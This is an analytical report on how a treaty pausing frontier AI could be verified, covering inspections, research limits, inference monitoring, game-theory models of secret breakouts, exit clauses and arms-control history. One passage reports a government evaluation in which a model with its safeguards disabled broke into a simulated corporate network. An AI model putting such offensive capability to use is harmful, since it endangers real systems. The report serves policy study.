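The MIRI draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country. Both the inspected country and the country that requested the visit must approve the inspectors. During the 24 hours before the inspectors enter, officials can watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave it. Inspectors would recognise a large data centre immediately from its server racks and cooling equipment.

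The harder problem is choosing which buildings to inspect. If a hidden data centre were in one of 1,000 plausible buildings, 20 random visits would have a 2% chance of finding it. If sales records, electricity data and informants reduced the list to 40 buildings, 20 visits would have a 50% chance. These numbers are invented, but they show how much inspections depend on good leads. Inspections replaced a chip register in the earlier fault tree, but they could do so only if intelligence services supplied those leads.

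Inspectors who only occasionally visit suspected sites, which may include military bases, would see less than inspectors stationed there permanently. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention also have the right to request inspections at short notice, but none has ever used it.

### Checking researchers

Verifying limits on research is harder because ideas leave little physical trace. In the 2025 talk, Scher called it one of the weak points of the plan. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, a workshop paper published in June, Scher (2026) lists 28 methods that could strengthen it, without deciding what research a treaty should forbid. Eight are meant to expose or deter secret projects. Twelve apply to organisations that declare themselves to inspectors because they could easily do forbidden research. Five concern the use of declared chips, and three aim to stop dangerous models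 and methods from being developed or spreading.

Scher assumes that at most tens of thousands of people are relevant to frontier AI development. Estimates range from thousands, counting only technical staff at the leading companies, to tens of millions, including all software engineers and employees of AI chip companies. Inspectors could manage interviews and employment checks for tens of thousands of people, but the researchers need very little equipment. About half of the new methods used in two prominent models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, came from work that used fewer than eight H100s. Scher knows of no reliable way to find every cluster that small. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and the larger tests are easier to detect.

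Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the best defence against secret projects. Governments could start using both quickly, and could pay informants as the US financial regulator does. The regulator gives informants 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. At declared organisations, an AI system could read all the code and alert a human inspector only when it found something suspicious. Inspectors would have to make sure the system was reliable and that no code bypassed it. They could also check training code on monitored chips for unfamiliar methods, which would prevent a secret project from using those chips to scale up its discoveries.

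The more intrusive options include monitoring software on researchers' computers, secure workplaces without personal devices, and lie detectors, which scientists have not shown to be reliable for screening. Scher warns that a government could misuse such powers to suppress opponents or legitimate research. Whistleblower channels carry much less of this risk.

Imperfect enforcement could still be useful. Scher guesses that a legal ban would reduce total effort on frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, mainly because most people and companies obey the law and investors would withdraw. If progress fell in proportion to effort, a cut to 10% would reduce a threefold yearly improvement to about 1.12-fold and a tenfold improvement to about 1.26-fold, both below the 1.35-fold rate at which a compute cap might last twenty years. But Scher calls the guess speculative, and a small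 group of good researchers might keep more than a proportional share of the progress.

Because the 28 methods overlap so much, probably none is individually necessary. But most of the methods for declared organisations and declared chips can't detect research at a secret data centre. Scher considers this the hardest problem, and expects it to get worse as AI takes over more of the research. A secret project now needs both chips and skilled people, and those people may reveal it. If AI could do the research, chips and a capable model would be enough. Scher is uncertain how easily governments could verify research limits.

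### When a treaty must also cover inference

A freeze on training is no longer enough once an existing model can cause a catastrophe directly or help build another model that could. In the second case, developers could obey the freeze and use their existing models to find better methods, until a dangerous training run fitted below the cap.

Monitoring inference is much harder than monitoring training because running a model takes so few chips. Sixteen H100s together have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold the largest openly available models. The clusters that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored could therefore run a dangerous model of that size. Governments would have to find and monitor much smaller groups of chips, or prevent anyone from obtaining the model. Deleting the model would not reassure other countries, because training normally leaves copies on many chips.

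At a known site, software could screen users' requests and the model's answers for forbidden work. Many AI companies already do this for other purposes, such as detecting attempts to make biological weapons. Proving to a foreign inspector that the screening covers everything would be much harder, and the inspector would have to examine private conversations and business secrets. Alternatively, chips could be restricted to running approved models. This would expose less of what users do, but regulators would have to be sure that each approved model couldn't do forbidden research. Nobody can yet put a reliable upper limit on what a model can do.

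When Scher and colleagues wrote their draft in 2025, they thought existing models did not clearly need such controls. The evidence from late 2026 is less reassuring. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes tests on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Specialists had reviewed its security, and nobody had deliberately left a way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). The testers had switched off the model's safeguards, the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the model some extra access at the start.

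OpenAI had already said it couldn't rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability for Astra. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. Breaking into a simulated network is far from threatening humanity's survival, but the result makes it hard to assume that every existing model would be safe in anyone's hands, especially without safeguards.

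METR's findings are more directly relevant to AI research. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny gives the main measurement as 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), but this falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. These central estimates imply that without help from AI, Anthropic would be improving its models only about 1.2 times as fast as before.

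AI is already making a large difference to AI research at one leading company, though humans still direct much of the work. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR also thinks those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

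Inspectors would therefore probably need to monitor inference during a long halt that began now, at least at the companies with the strongest models. Monitoring inference might matter less in a short pause, because AI would have less time to improve the methods. While only a few companies hold these models, inspectors could concentrate on those companies' data centres. If someone published or stole the weights, or if open developers caught up, inspectors would have to cover small clusters everywhere. Securing model weights and limiting their release would therefore matter much more than in a treaty that dealt only with training.

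The time available may be short. In 2025, openly available models were 6 to 10 months behind the leading ones in AISI's internal tests of hacking ability, and the gap was smaller in later tests. AISI cautions that these results don't show whether open models will match the leading models' most recent jumps as quickly.

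## Game theory: monitoring, response time and exit terms

Detecting a violation is useful only if the other parties still have time to respond, and it deters violations only if governments expect the response to hurt them. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, can show how much detection is needed for deterrence. The fullest attempt to do this for AI is *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) by Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University. Gan models a leading country and a follower that agree to pause AI development for 36 months, and calculates how long both would want to keep the agreement.

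### Four outcomes for each country

During the pause, both countries stop making AI more capable but continue safety research. Either could secretly carry on, which is called a breakout. Gan gives each country the same value for each outcome:

| | The other country pauses | The other country advances |
|---|---|---|
| This country pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| This country advances | 3.2 | 1.0 |

The figures rest on assumptions about survival, power and cost. Surviving is worth 1 to a country. Strategic control is worth a further 4, which the two countries share equally unless one of them breaks out successfully. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if neither country advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Developing AI costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. Mutual restraint is therefore worth

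0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5,

and a successful breakout is worth

0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2.

Without monitoring, the two countries face a prisoner's dilemma. If one country doesn't advance, the other gets 3.2 by advancing and 2.5 by not advancing. If one does advance, the other gets 1.0 by advancing too and 0.6 by not advancing. Each therefore advances and gets 1.0, although both would get 2.5 if neither advanced.

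### How much monitoring deters cheating, and what it may cost

Suppose that monitoring would expose a secret programme at an average rate of m findings a month, and that the other country has w months to act before the breakout succeeds. This period is the response window. The chance that no finding comes in time is e^(−mw), and the cheat then gets 3.2. If a finding does come in time, the other country restarts its own programme and both get 1.0. On average, cheating is worth

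1.0 + 2.2 × e^(−mw).

Complying is worth 2.5, so cheating doesn't pay if

m ≥ ln(2.2 / 1.5) / w = 0.383 / w.

With a 12-month window, 0.032 findings a month are enough, or an average of one every 31 months. Halving the window doubles the monitoring needed.

Monitoring also costs money, and no country will spend more on it than it gains from the agreement. Here the gain is 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5. Gan assumes that monitoring costs each country 27 × m, so neither will pay for more than 1.5 / 27 = 0.056 findings a month. An agreement is possible only if the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains:

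0.383 / w ≤ 0.056.

The window must therefore be at least 6.9 months.

The condition sets a total rate of findings, whatever their source, so a whistleblower's report counts as much as an inspector's. In this model, a treaty needs some monitoring but doesn't have to use a particular method.

### Why the agreement has a deadline

The follower starts six months behind but needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped, because it gets 81% of its early progress by picking up the leader's methods and has less to pick up as the gap closes. Gan assumes that computing capacity keeps doubling every six months during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later runs faster.

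| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Findings a month needed | Value of cooperating after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 0.067 | 0.70 |

At month 18.9, the catch-up time falls to the minimum of 6.9 months, and cooperation is worth no more to each country than the 1.0 it would get from racing. Inspectors could still deter a breakout after that, but neither country would want to pay them. Neither country's AI has improved in the meantime, so a government that watched only the leader's visible advantage would not notice that its time to respond had fallen by more than 40%.

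### Provisions that buy time

Gan varies the assumptions to see what moves the deadline, and most of the changes correspond to something negotiators could put in a treaty.

| Change to the model | Last month in which cooperation holds | Related provision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.9 | Inspection at the assumed cost |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 | Cheaper inspection |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never starts | |
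| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 | A verified duty to do safety research |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 | A ready response |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 | |
| Computing capacity doubles every three months | 10.9 | Limits on compute growth |

The half-cost figure of 31.8 months is close to the end of the 36-month pause. After that, too little time remains for a breakout to succeed before the leader restarts anyway. But Plan A's pause would last five years, so the follower's catch-up time would keep falling, and by Gan's equations even half-cost monitoring would become too expensive at about month 36.

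A limit on computing capacity could remove the deadline. Gan doesn't calculate this case, but the catch-up time in the model shrinks only because capacity grows. If a treaty froze capacity, a breakout in the last year would take as long as one in the first. If capacity instead doubled once a year, as Plan A allows before its pause, the deadline would come after roughly three years. Better methods would also speed up a secret programme, so the limit would work only if research on more capable AI stopped too, as it does under Gan's pause.

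The duty to do safety research adds 6.6 months, even though it doesn't block any route to superintelligence and a removal test would class it as dispensable. In the model, it makes cooperation safer and so more valuable. Gan's simulations suggest that if the follower did as much safety research as the leader, the risk of catastrophe during a 36-month pause would fall by 32%. This lowers the assumed 10% risk to 6.8% and raises the value of cooperating from 2.5 to 2.6, so both countries will pay for more monitoring and have less reason to cheat. The duty still helps if checking compliance with it raises the cost of monitoring by less than 27%.

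A ready response requires governments to decide in advance what counts as a finding and who may act on it. Arguing over these questions for two months would bring the deadline forward by eight months. A council that acts only by consensus, like the one in the MIRI draft, could easily take that long, so the draft's emergency powers may matter more than they appear to.

Security can also gain time. If it halved the rate at which the follower absorbs the leader's methods, the follower's initial catch-up time would rise from 12 months to 14.9. Plan A's open research would probably shorten that time.

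### Deterring a breakout and preventing one

Monitoring that is just enough to deter a breakout would usually fail to stop one. At that threshold, the chance of catching a cheat in time is about 32%, so about 68% of attempted breakouts would succeed. A rational government with Gan's values would still comply, because the expected loss from being caught would cancel the expected gain from succeeding.

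To hold the success rate to 5%, monitoring would have to produce

m = ln(20) / 12 ≈ 0.25 findings a month

at the start of the pause, about four and a half times the 0.056 that the countries would pay for. By month 18.9, the requirement would be about 0.43. Even if both countries spent their entire gain on monitoring from the beginning, 51% of breakouts would succeed. Getting down to 5% within their budget would take monitoring at less than a quarter of the assumed cost.

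Nuclear inspectors aim for a much higher probability of detection than Gan's threshold. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) models detection on IAEA standards, which set a target of about 90% for significant diversions of material. In Gan's model, reaching 90% would require 0.19 findings a month, which is also far more than the parties would pay for.

How much this matters depends on how often governments would attempt a breakout. If 68% of attempts succeed and a treaty must keep the total risk below 5%, the chance that anyone makes an attempt must stay below about 7%. Deterrence might achieve that between cautious governments that understand each other's aims. It would not stop a leader who valued control more than Gan assumes or who wrongly thought the inspectors could not detect a breakout.

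A breakout succeeds in the model when the follower overtakes the leader's paused AI, which the follower can do without creating superintelligence. Even if the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits the full 36 months, the leader is still the first to reach AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, at month 39.6. Parties to a treaty meant only to prevent superintelligence would therefore have longer to respond than Gan's window suggests, unless a temporary lead let the follower disable its rival.

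### How far the result depends on the assumed values

Gan says that no evidence guides the values assigned to survival and control, and calls the other inputs illustrative, so the figure of 18.9 months is not a forecast. The more reliable result is that the window shrinks as capacity grows, which happens in every variant Gan tries that has a window.

The deadline depends heavily on the model's assumptions. A follower that had as much computing power as the leader but was six months behind would catch up in 4.4 months, and no agreement could start at the baseline cost. An agreement could start at half that cost, because the window would need to be only 3.45 months. If the leader expected to win 55% of the control in an open race instead of half, the follower would gain less from cooperating and the deadline would fall to month 10.8. Gan fixes the leader's own breakout window at 12 months,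 but if that window shrinks as capacity grows, the deadline falls to month 12.4.

Perceptions of risk can also undo the agreement. Deterrence works only if the other country would restart its programme after catching a cheat. In the baseline it would, since racing is worth 1.0 and waiting only 0.6. But if a race carried more than about a 53% chance of catastrophe, with the other assumptions unchanged, waiting would be the better choice and the threat to restart would not be credible. Gan finds this problem with the underlying scenario's risks, which give an immediate race an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. No agreement can then hold until 6.1 months of safety research have made a race more survivable, and the agreement lasts only until month 10.4. If a race carries a 28% risk instead, the threat is credible at once, but cooperation is worth so little that the agreement fails almost immediately.

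Gan's model includes only the threat to race, which becomes weaker as the danger from superintelligence grows. The governments most afraid of superintelligence would therefore need a response that doesn't involve building it, such as the sanctions and force in the MIRI draft.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) rejects the prisoner's dilemma altogether. It argues that a race to superintelligence is so likely to end in war, loss of control or domestic tyranny that a well-informed state would not want to break out even if it could. The paper calls the resulting game a trust dilemma. In its example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and mutual racing 1, while a state that races alone gets 2 and its restrained rival gets nothing. A state would then race only if it expected the other to race. If p is the chance that the other state holds back, restraint is the better choice when

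10p > 2p + 1 × (1 − p),

which means when p is above one in nine, or about 11%. Verification could be far from perfect and still provide that much confidence. The paper also expects strong enforcement to be unnecessary, so a treaty could be much shorter.

The two models disagree mainly about how dangerous a lone breakout would be to the country attempting it. By Gan's formula, a breakout is worth less than cooperation once its risk of catastrophe exceeds 34%, compared with the 20% Gan assumes, and the prisoner's dilemma then becomes a trust dilemma. Many AI researchers would put the risk above 34%, and many would put it below. Each government's choice also depends on what it believes about its own programme, and it may be overconfident. *The Manhattan Trap* itself describes a state that would go ahead because it is 90% sure it could control superintelligence and thinks there is a 20% chance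 that its rival will build it first. It would be unwise to drop monitoring or enforcement on the assumption that every future leader will share the drafters' fears.

Gan's model also leaves out false alarms, non-members and renegotiation. False alarms could make cooperation harder, though repeated dealings between the same two countries could make it easier. Meeting the condition makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it, because both countries will still race if each expects the other to.

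### When inspection makes a country less safe

Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) treat that amount as usually negligible and point to a different drawback. Inspectors who check for forbidden weapons may also learn where a country's other weapons are, how its factories work or how poorly defended it is. The inspecting side could use this knowledge in a war or an arms race.

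An agreement therefore needs enough transparency to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting country would gain more by exploiting what it learns than by keeping the agreement. If deterring cheating takes more transparency than that, no agreement is possible. Coe and Vaynman show that in their model this is the only obstacle that can't be overcome. If inspections revealed only whether a country was complying, the parties could always find a workable level of transparency, however strong the temptation to cheat.

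To express the same limit in Gan's units, suppose, using an invented figure, that monitoring would expose dangerous military secrets if it produced more than 0.03 findings a month. The two countries need 0.032 findings a month at the start and would pay for 0.056, so they could afford the monitoring they need but couldn't safely allow it.

Coe and Vaynman support the argument with cases from arms races that account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to count. They failed to limit armies and air forces, which would have required inspections. Britain resisted inspections partly because they would have revealed how low its stocks of war material were. Iraq obstructed inspections in the 1990s even after suspending its weapons programmes, because the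 United States was trying to overthrow Saddam Hussein and the sites included his palaces and the office responsible for his personal security.

In 1987, by contrast, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on inspections to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles. American negotiators first proposed access to almost any missile facility at any time, but their own government realised it couldn't accept this either. They settled for less access and a sensor at a factory exit that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the details of permitted ones. The Soviet Union could have hidden some violations, but the Americans judged the remaining risk acceptable, and reducing the inspections helped make the treaty possible.

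For AI, this reasoning favours satellite images of large data centres and checks at chip factories, and counts heavily against the whole-lab inspection that AI Frontiers proposes. *The Manhattan Trap* also applies it to the treaty's scope. Military and civilian uses of general AI are hard to tell apart, and both sides will use it widely, so a treaty covering all AI would need intrusive checks at sensitive sites. A project to build superintelligence should be easier to recognise from its enormous data centres. States could further reduce the risk from inspections by keeping these data centres separate from the computers that run military AI. *The Manhattan Trap* acknowledges that superintelligence projects would be harder to recognise if better methods or distributed training allowed them to be much smaller.

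Coe and Vaynman suggest other ways to ease the conflict. An independent inspectorate could report only whether a country was complying, provided both sides trusted it to be impartial and to keep their secrets. A government might not trust it, because the CIA penetrated earlier inspection teams in Iraq. Better sensing from outside a country would reduce the need to send inspectors in. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) recommends developing secure, affordable ways to check AI hardware that protect privacy. These would ease both Gan's constraint and Coe and Vaynman's. Baker also suggests building an incomplete verification system now, with the legal powers to close its gaps quickly if governments later want to.

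A lightly monitored treaty may also suit some rivals better than others. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that political upheaval, such as a change of leader, can make arms control possible. Rivals that had relied on informal understandings then tend to choose lightly monitored agreements, while those that had expected deception try agreements with intensive verification. The United States and China each suspect the other of hiding chips, which puts them closer to the second group. Fewer checks would help only if enough remained to deter cheating.

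### How long a treaty should last

A time limit can partly replace monitoring. In Gan's model, the leader restarts when the pause ends, whether or not anyone has detected cheating. A single pause of less than 12 months would keep the leader ahead of a secret programme even without inspections. A series of renewals wouldn't, because the follower needs less time to catch up at each one. A time limit also wouldn't help a follower that feared cheating by the leader.

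*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines how a longer agreement should end. It assumes that China and the members of NATO have signed an agreement to cap training compute, and rates seven ways to decide when to relax the cap. It rates them on accuracy (whether the rule tracks when AI has become safe to develop), verifiability (whether everyone can tell if the condition has been met), sovereignty (whether governments keep control over their own policy) and precedent (whether similar rules have worked before).

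| Way to relax or end the agreement | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule for ending it | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| Absence of AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Creation of a global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
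| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Leaving the rule to be written later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

Finke considers accuracy the most important criterion, followed by sovereignty. Progress in safety and preparedness is the only rule rated high for accuracy, but researchers don't agree on how to test for it. A time limit is easy to apply but isn't tied to the danger. Developers who expected the treaty to lapse could also spend its last years preparing to race. At the growth rate in Gan's model, computing capacity would be about 1,000 times as large after five years.

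Finke therefore combines several of the options. The treaty would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap. If governments couldn't agree on them, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it. This shortens the initial negotiation by postponing its hardest question. It also gives an advantage to any government that wants the treaty to end, because an extension needs agreement too. Drafters could reverse that advantage by making the treaty continue unless the parties agreed to end it.

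### Whether a treaty needs an exit clause

Finke would also let a single state withdraw after extraordinary events, with four months' notice, in case a non-member acquires enough chips to catch up. The fastest anyone has built a large data centre is about four months, so members could leave in time to stay ahead. If no non-member could develop frontier AI, Finke would leave out the clause, partly because other countries have disputed past withdrawals. For example, most states do not recognise North Korea's departure from the nuclear non-proliferation treaty.

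If a superintelligence treaty had no exit clause, the default rules of treaty law would govern withdrawal. Helfer's *Terminating Treaties* explains that under the 1969 Vienna Convention, a state can't withdraw from a treaty without an exit clause unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. A state that is allowed to withdraw must give twelve months' notice. One of the jurists who prepared the rules wanted them to say expressly that disarmament treaties continue indefinitely, but the drafters chose vaguer wording, so lawyers could argue either way about a superintelligence treaty. In practice, some governments have simply announced that they were leaving a treaty. When North Korea tried to leave a human rights covenant in 1997, the United Nations told it that it couldn't. A similar ruling would not stop a government from switching its chips back on.

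An exit clause can also make a treaty more attractive. Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger (2020), in *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences*, studied 619 environmental agreements and found that states were more likely to sign those with longer notice periods for withdrawal. A plausible reason is that each government gets a way out and some protection against others leaving suddenly. But few of the agreements had long notice periods, and signing a fisheries agreement is a much smaller commitment than giving up advanced AI.

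This evidence favours the twelve months' notice in the MIRI draft over Finke's four. A long notice period gives the remaining members time to prepare, and it may outlast the government that gave notice. The Paris climate agreement barred withdrawal for three years and then required a year's notice, so the United States was outside it for only 107 days before a new president rejoined. The United States later withdrew again. The drawback, and Finke's concern, is that a member that saw a non-member racing ahead would have to wait a year to leave, and might cheat instead. The MIRI draft relies on stopping the non-member, so a long notice period is safe only if the treaty also keeps its export controls and sanctions.

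An exit clause is therefore not strictly necessary, but a treaty without one would probably attract fewer members, and departures would be more disputed but still possible. A clause that let a country leave quickly and keep its chips would do more harm than having no clause. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 let any party end it after a minimum term of about 14 years, with two years' notice. Finke cites that treaty's relative success as a reason to do without withdrawal rights, but it is a better precedent for making exit slow than for forbidding it.

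## Case histories: what happened when treaties left provisions out

Governments have been leaving provisions out of arms treaties for a century, and each omission serves as a removal test on a real treaty. These tests are imperfect because negotiators usually drop a provision when some government won't accept it, and whatever made that government refuse may also explain what it does afterwards. If a country rejects inspections because it already plans to cheat, the lack of inspections only partly explains why it gets away with cheating.

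### Banning only what outsiders can check

The Soviet Union first proposed a ban on nuclear tests in 1955, and governments argued about it for eight years. In 1958 scientists from both sides of the Cold War designed a network of about 170 monitoring stations. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) reports that the scientists expected the network to detect explosions in the air down to one kiloton and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons.

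Underground tests were the obstacle, because their tremors can look like small earthquakes. The United States wanted inspectors to visit the sites of some unexplained tremors. It first asked for 20 visits a year and later treated 8 to 10 as enough, and Kennedy was eventually willing to consider 5 or 6. The Soviet Union offered 2 or 3, but in July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew the offer and refused to allow any. He wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was, which is the danger Coe and Vaynman describe.

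The negotiators then left underground tests out. They needed only ten days to agree on banning tests in the air, in space and under water, where each side could detect explosions from outside the other's territory (Kimball and Boese 2003, *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*). The resulting Partial Test Ban Treaty has five short articles and provides for no inspectors.

The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing in the atmosphere, although France and China, which hadn't signed, continued until 1974 and 1980 respectively. But the treaty did little to slow the arms race. The yearly figures in the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* add up to 568 American and Soviet tests by the end of 1963 and 1,177 after that, nearly all of them underground. The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, thinks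 the treaty helped slow the spread of nuclear weapons to other countries because underground tests cost much more.

Even the narrow ban had a part that was hard to enforce. It forbids any explosion that sends radioactive debris across a border, as underground tests sometimes did. According to the National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013), the superpowers tacitly agreed to keep their disputes about these leaks secret.

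Inspections may also have been less necessary than American officials thought. During the talks, new data suggested that the scientists of 1958 had been too optimistic about telling underground tests from earthquakes. This hardened the American position, but Burr and Montford note that the data turned out to be misleading. A provision can therefore look necessary because of a technical mistake. Still, detection has never been good enough to end the argument. Trevithick (2026) reports in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* that the United States recently blew up a tunnel with conventional explosives to learn how to recognise a nuclear test muffled by a large cavity, which it suspects China of conducting.

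A superintelligence treaty that covered only giant data centres would follow the same approach as a nuclear test ban that allowed underground tests. Governments could agree on it quickly because satellites can find the data centres. Developers would then turn to smaller clusters and better methods. Underground testing was expensive, but it still let weapons designers do most of what they wanted. Small training runs might let AI developers do the same if new methods work well at that scale.

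### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans an entire class of weapons but has no inspectors. In 1971 the Soviet Union agreed to support a ban only if the text left out verification, and the United States and Britain accepted that condition to keep the Soviet Union involved. The United States had little to lose, since it had renounced biological weapons in 1969. Cross (2021) reports that the American negotiator regarded the convention as a "gentleman's agreement".

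A member that suspects another of a violation can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, according to NTI, a group that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats. The Soviet Union could have vetoed any Security Council investigation of itself. The MIRI draft gives the United States and China the same veto power over inspections.

The Soviet Union was starting a huge expansion of its biological weapons programme at about the time it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. Pandora Report's *Forging the Biological Weapon Convention* (2025) describes how a network called Biopreparat turned smallpox and Marburg virus into weapons at sites that supposedly developed vaccines. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people.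 Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. American intelligence suspected that the anthrax had come from the site, but nobody could prove it until after the Soviet Union collapsed. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme was as old as the convention and still active.

Inspections might not have stopped the programme. NTI points out that any country with a developed pharmaceutical industry could make biological weapons. A vaccine laboratory also looks much the same whatever its purpose. After the Gulf War, UN inspectors in Iraq had far wider powers than any treaty gives, but they still didn't get Iraq to admit to its biological weapons until 1995. *Nuclear blindness*, an overview of the Soviet and Iraqi programmes, notes that Western experts never managed to visit Russia's military facilities, even after the Cold War.

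If the United States and Britain had insisted on inspections, the Soviet Union would probably have stayed out and run the same weapons programme. Dropping the inspections may not have made that programme any larger. But it left honest members with no way to prove that they were complying, so Russia and the United States still accuse each other of breaking the rules. It also let the Soviet Union take credit for a ban it was ignoring. For AI, this means a treaty without inspections would be a poor reason for any government to relax its defences.

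Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, members declare their stocks and factories, and inspectors from an organisation in The Hague check them. By 2023 the inspectors had confirmed the destruction of every declared stockpile, more than 70,000 tonnes. They have been less successful with weapons that governments hid. Syria joined in 2013, gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and continued to attack people with sarin and chlorine. In 2018, a year after Russia finished destroying its declared stocks, Russian operatives used a nerve agent in England.

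The chemical convention has clearly worked better than the biological one, but inspections are not the only difference. Armies store chemical weapons by the tonne, which makes them easier to find than germs. Governments also negotiated the chemical convention as the Cold War ended, when Moscow had become more willing to accept inspections. The comparison is good evidence that inspectors can verify disarmament a government has agreed to, but much weaker evidence that they can find a secret programme.

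### Inspectors who saw only declared sites

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, forbids all but five members to have nuclear weapons. It relies on IAEA inspectors, but in practice they checked only what governments declared. Iraq was a member from the beginning. In the 1980s it secretly tried several ways of enriching uranium, and did some of the work in the complex where inspectors regularly checked its declared fuel. The inspectors discovered the scale of the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and the Security Council gave them much greater access.

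The IAEA already had the legal power to request special inspections of undeclared sites, but it had little information about where to look. It used the power against North Korea in 1993. North Korea refused and announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Iraq's programme led governments to agree on the Additional Protocol in 1997. A country that accepts it must report much more of its nuclear industry, including the manufacture of centrifuges, and let inspectors visit more places at short notice and collect dust that may hold traces of secret work. More than 140 countries have brought it into force. But it is voluntary, so it often doesn't apply in the countries where other governments most want it. Syria never brought it into force, and Iran has applied it only in some years.

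The NPT case is relevant to the fault tree in which a chip register and challenge inspections could replace each other. A government that hides a site will also leave it off the register. A register could replace inspections only if someone checked it against records that the suspected government didn't control, such as the sales records of foreign chip factories. Checking would be much harder in China once Chinese factories made most of the chips used there.

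The NPT also looked complete for 21 years. Evading it took no ingenuity, but an analyst who trusted its inspection record would have seen no way to do it. Without the war, the gap might have gone unnoticed until Iraq had a bomb.

### Rivalry moves to what is left uncapped

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the American, British and Japanese battle fleets to a ratio of 5:5:3 and made the three countries scrap ships. It also set much lower limits for France and Italy. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Washington Naval Treaty*, it capped cruisers at 10,000 tons each but did not limit their number. Leaving out that limit made agreement easier. France had wanted twice the battleship tonnage it got, and an encyclopedia article, also titled *Washington Naval Treaty*, attributes France's consent partly to concessions on cruisers and submarines.

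Navies soon treated the size limit as a target and planned cruisers of almost exactly 10,000 tons, with the largest guns allowed. The three main powers met in Geneva in 1927 to close the gap but failed. A history published by the U.S. Naval Institute attributes the failure to clashing priorities, bad tempers and leaders who had not staked their reputations on success. By 1930 the world economy had collapsed, and governments were desperate to save money. In London the three powers agreed to limit heavy cruisers to 18 for the United States, 15 for Britain and 12 for Japan (Naval Gazing, 2019).

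The original treaty was still useful despite the gap. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, historians generally agree that the naval limits reduced military spending and improved relations for a time. The cruiser race was also slower than the battleship race would have been. In the 1920s Congress authorised eight large cruisers but initially paid for only two.

Closing the gap caused a political fight in Japan. Japanese admirals had wanted 70% of the American strength in cruisers, but Japan got only two-thirds as many heavy cruisers as the United States. Prime Minister Hamaguchi forced the deal through with the emperor's help. He was shot six weeks after winning final approval and later died of his wounds. Opponents of the treaty gradually took over the Japanese navy, and in January 1936 Japan walked out of the next conference. Many other things, including its invasion of Manchuria, were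 pushing Japan the same way, so the cruiser limits weren't the only cause. But the case suggests that adding a provision later can reduce support for the whole agreement.

The treaty also changed what navies developed. It let each party convert two unfinished battleships or battlecruisers into aircraft carriers, and Japan's two, the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*, later launched aircraft against Pearl Harbor. The treaty barred the United States from strengthening its island bases in the western Pacific, so American officers worked on carriers, longer-range submarines and ways of fighting far from home. The U.S. Naval Institute credits treaty limits and tight budgets with making the American navy more innovative and better prepared for the war.

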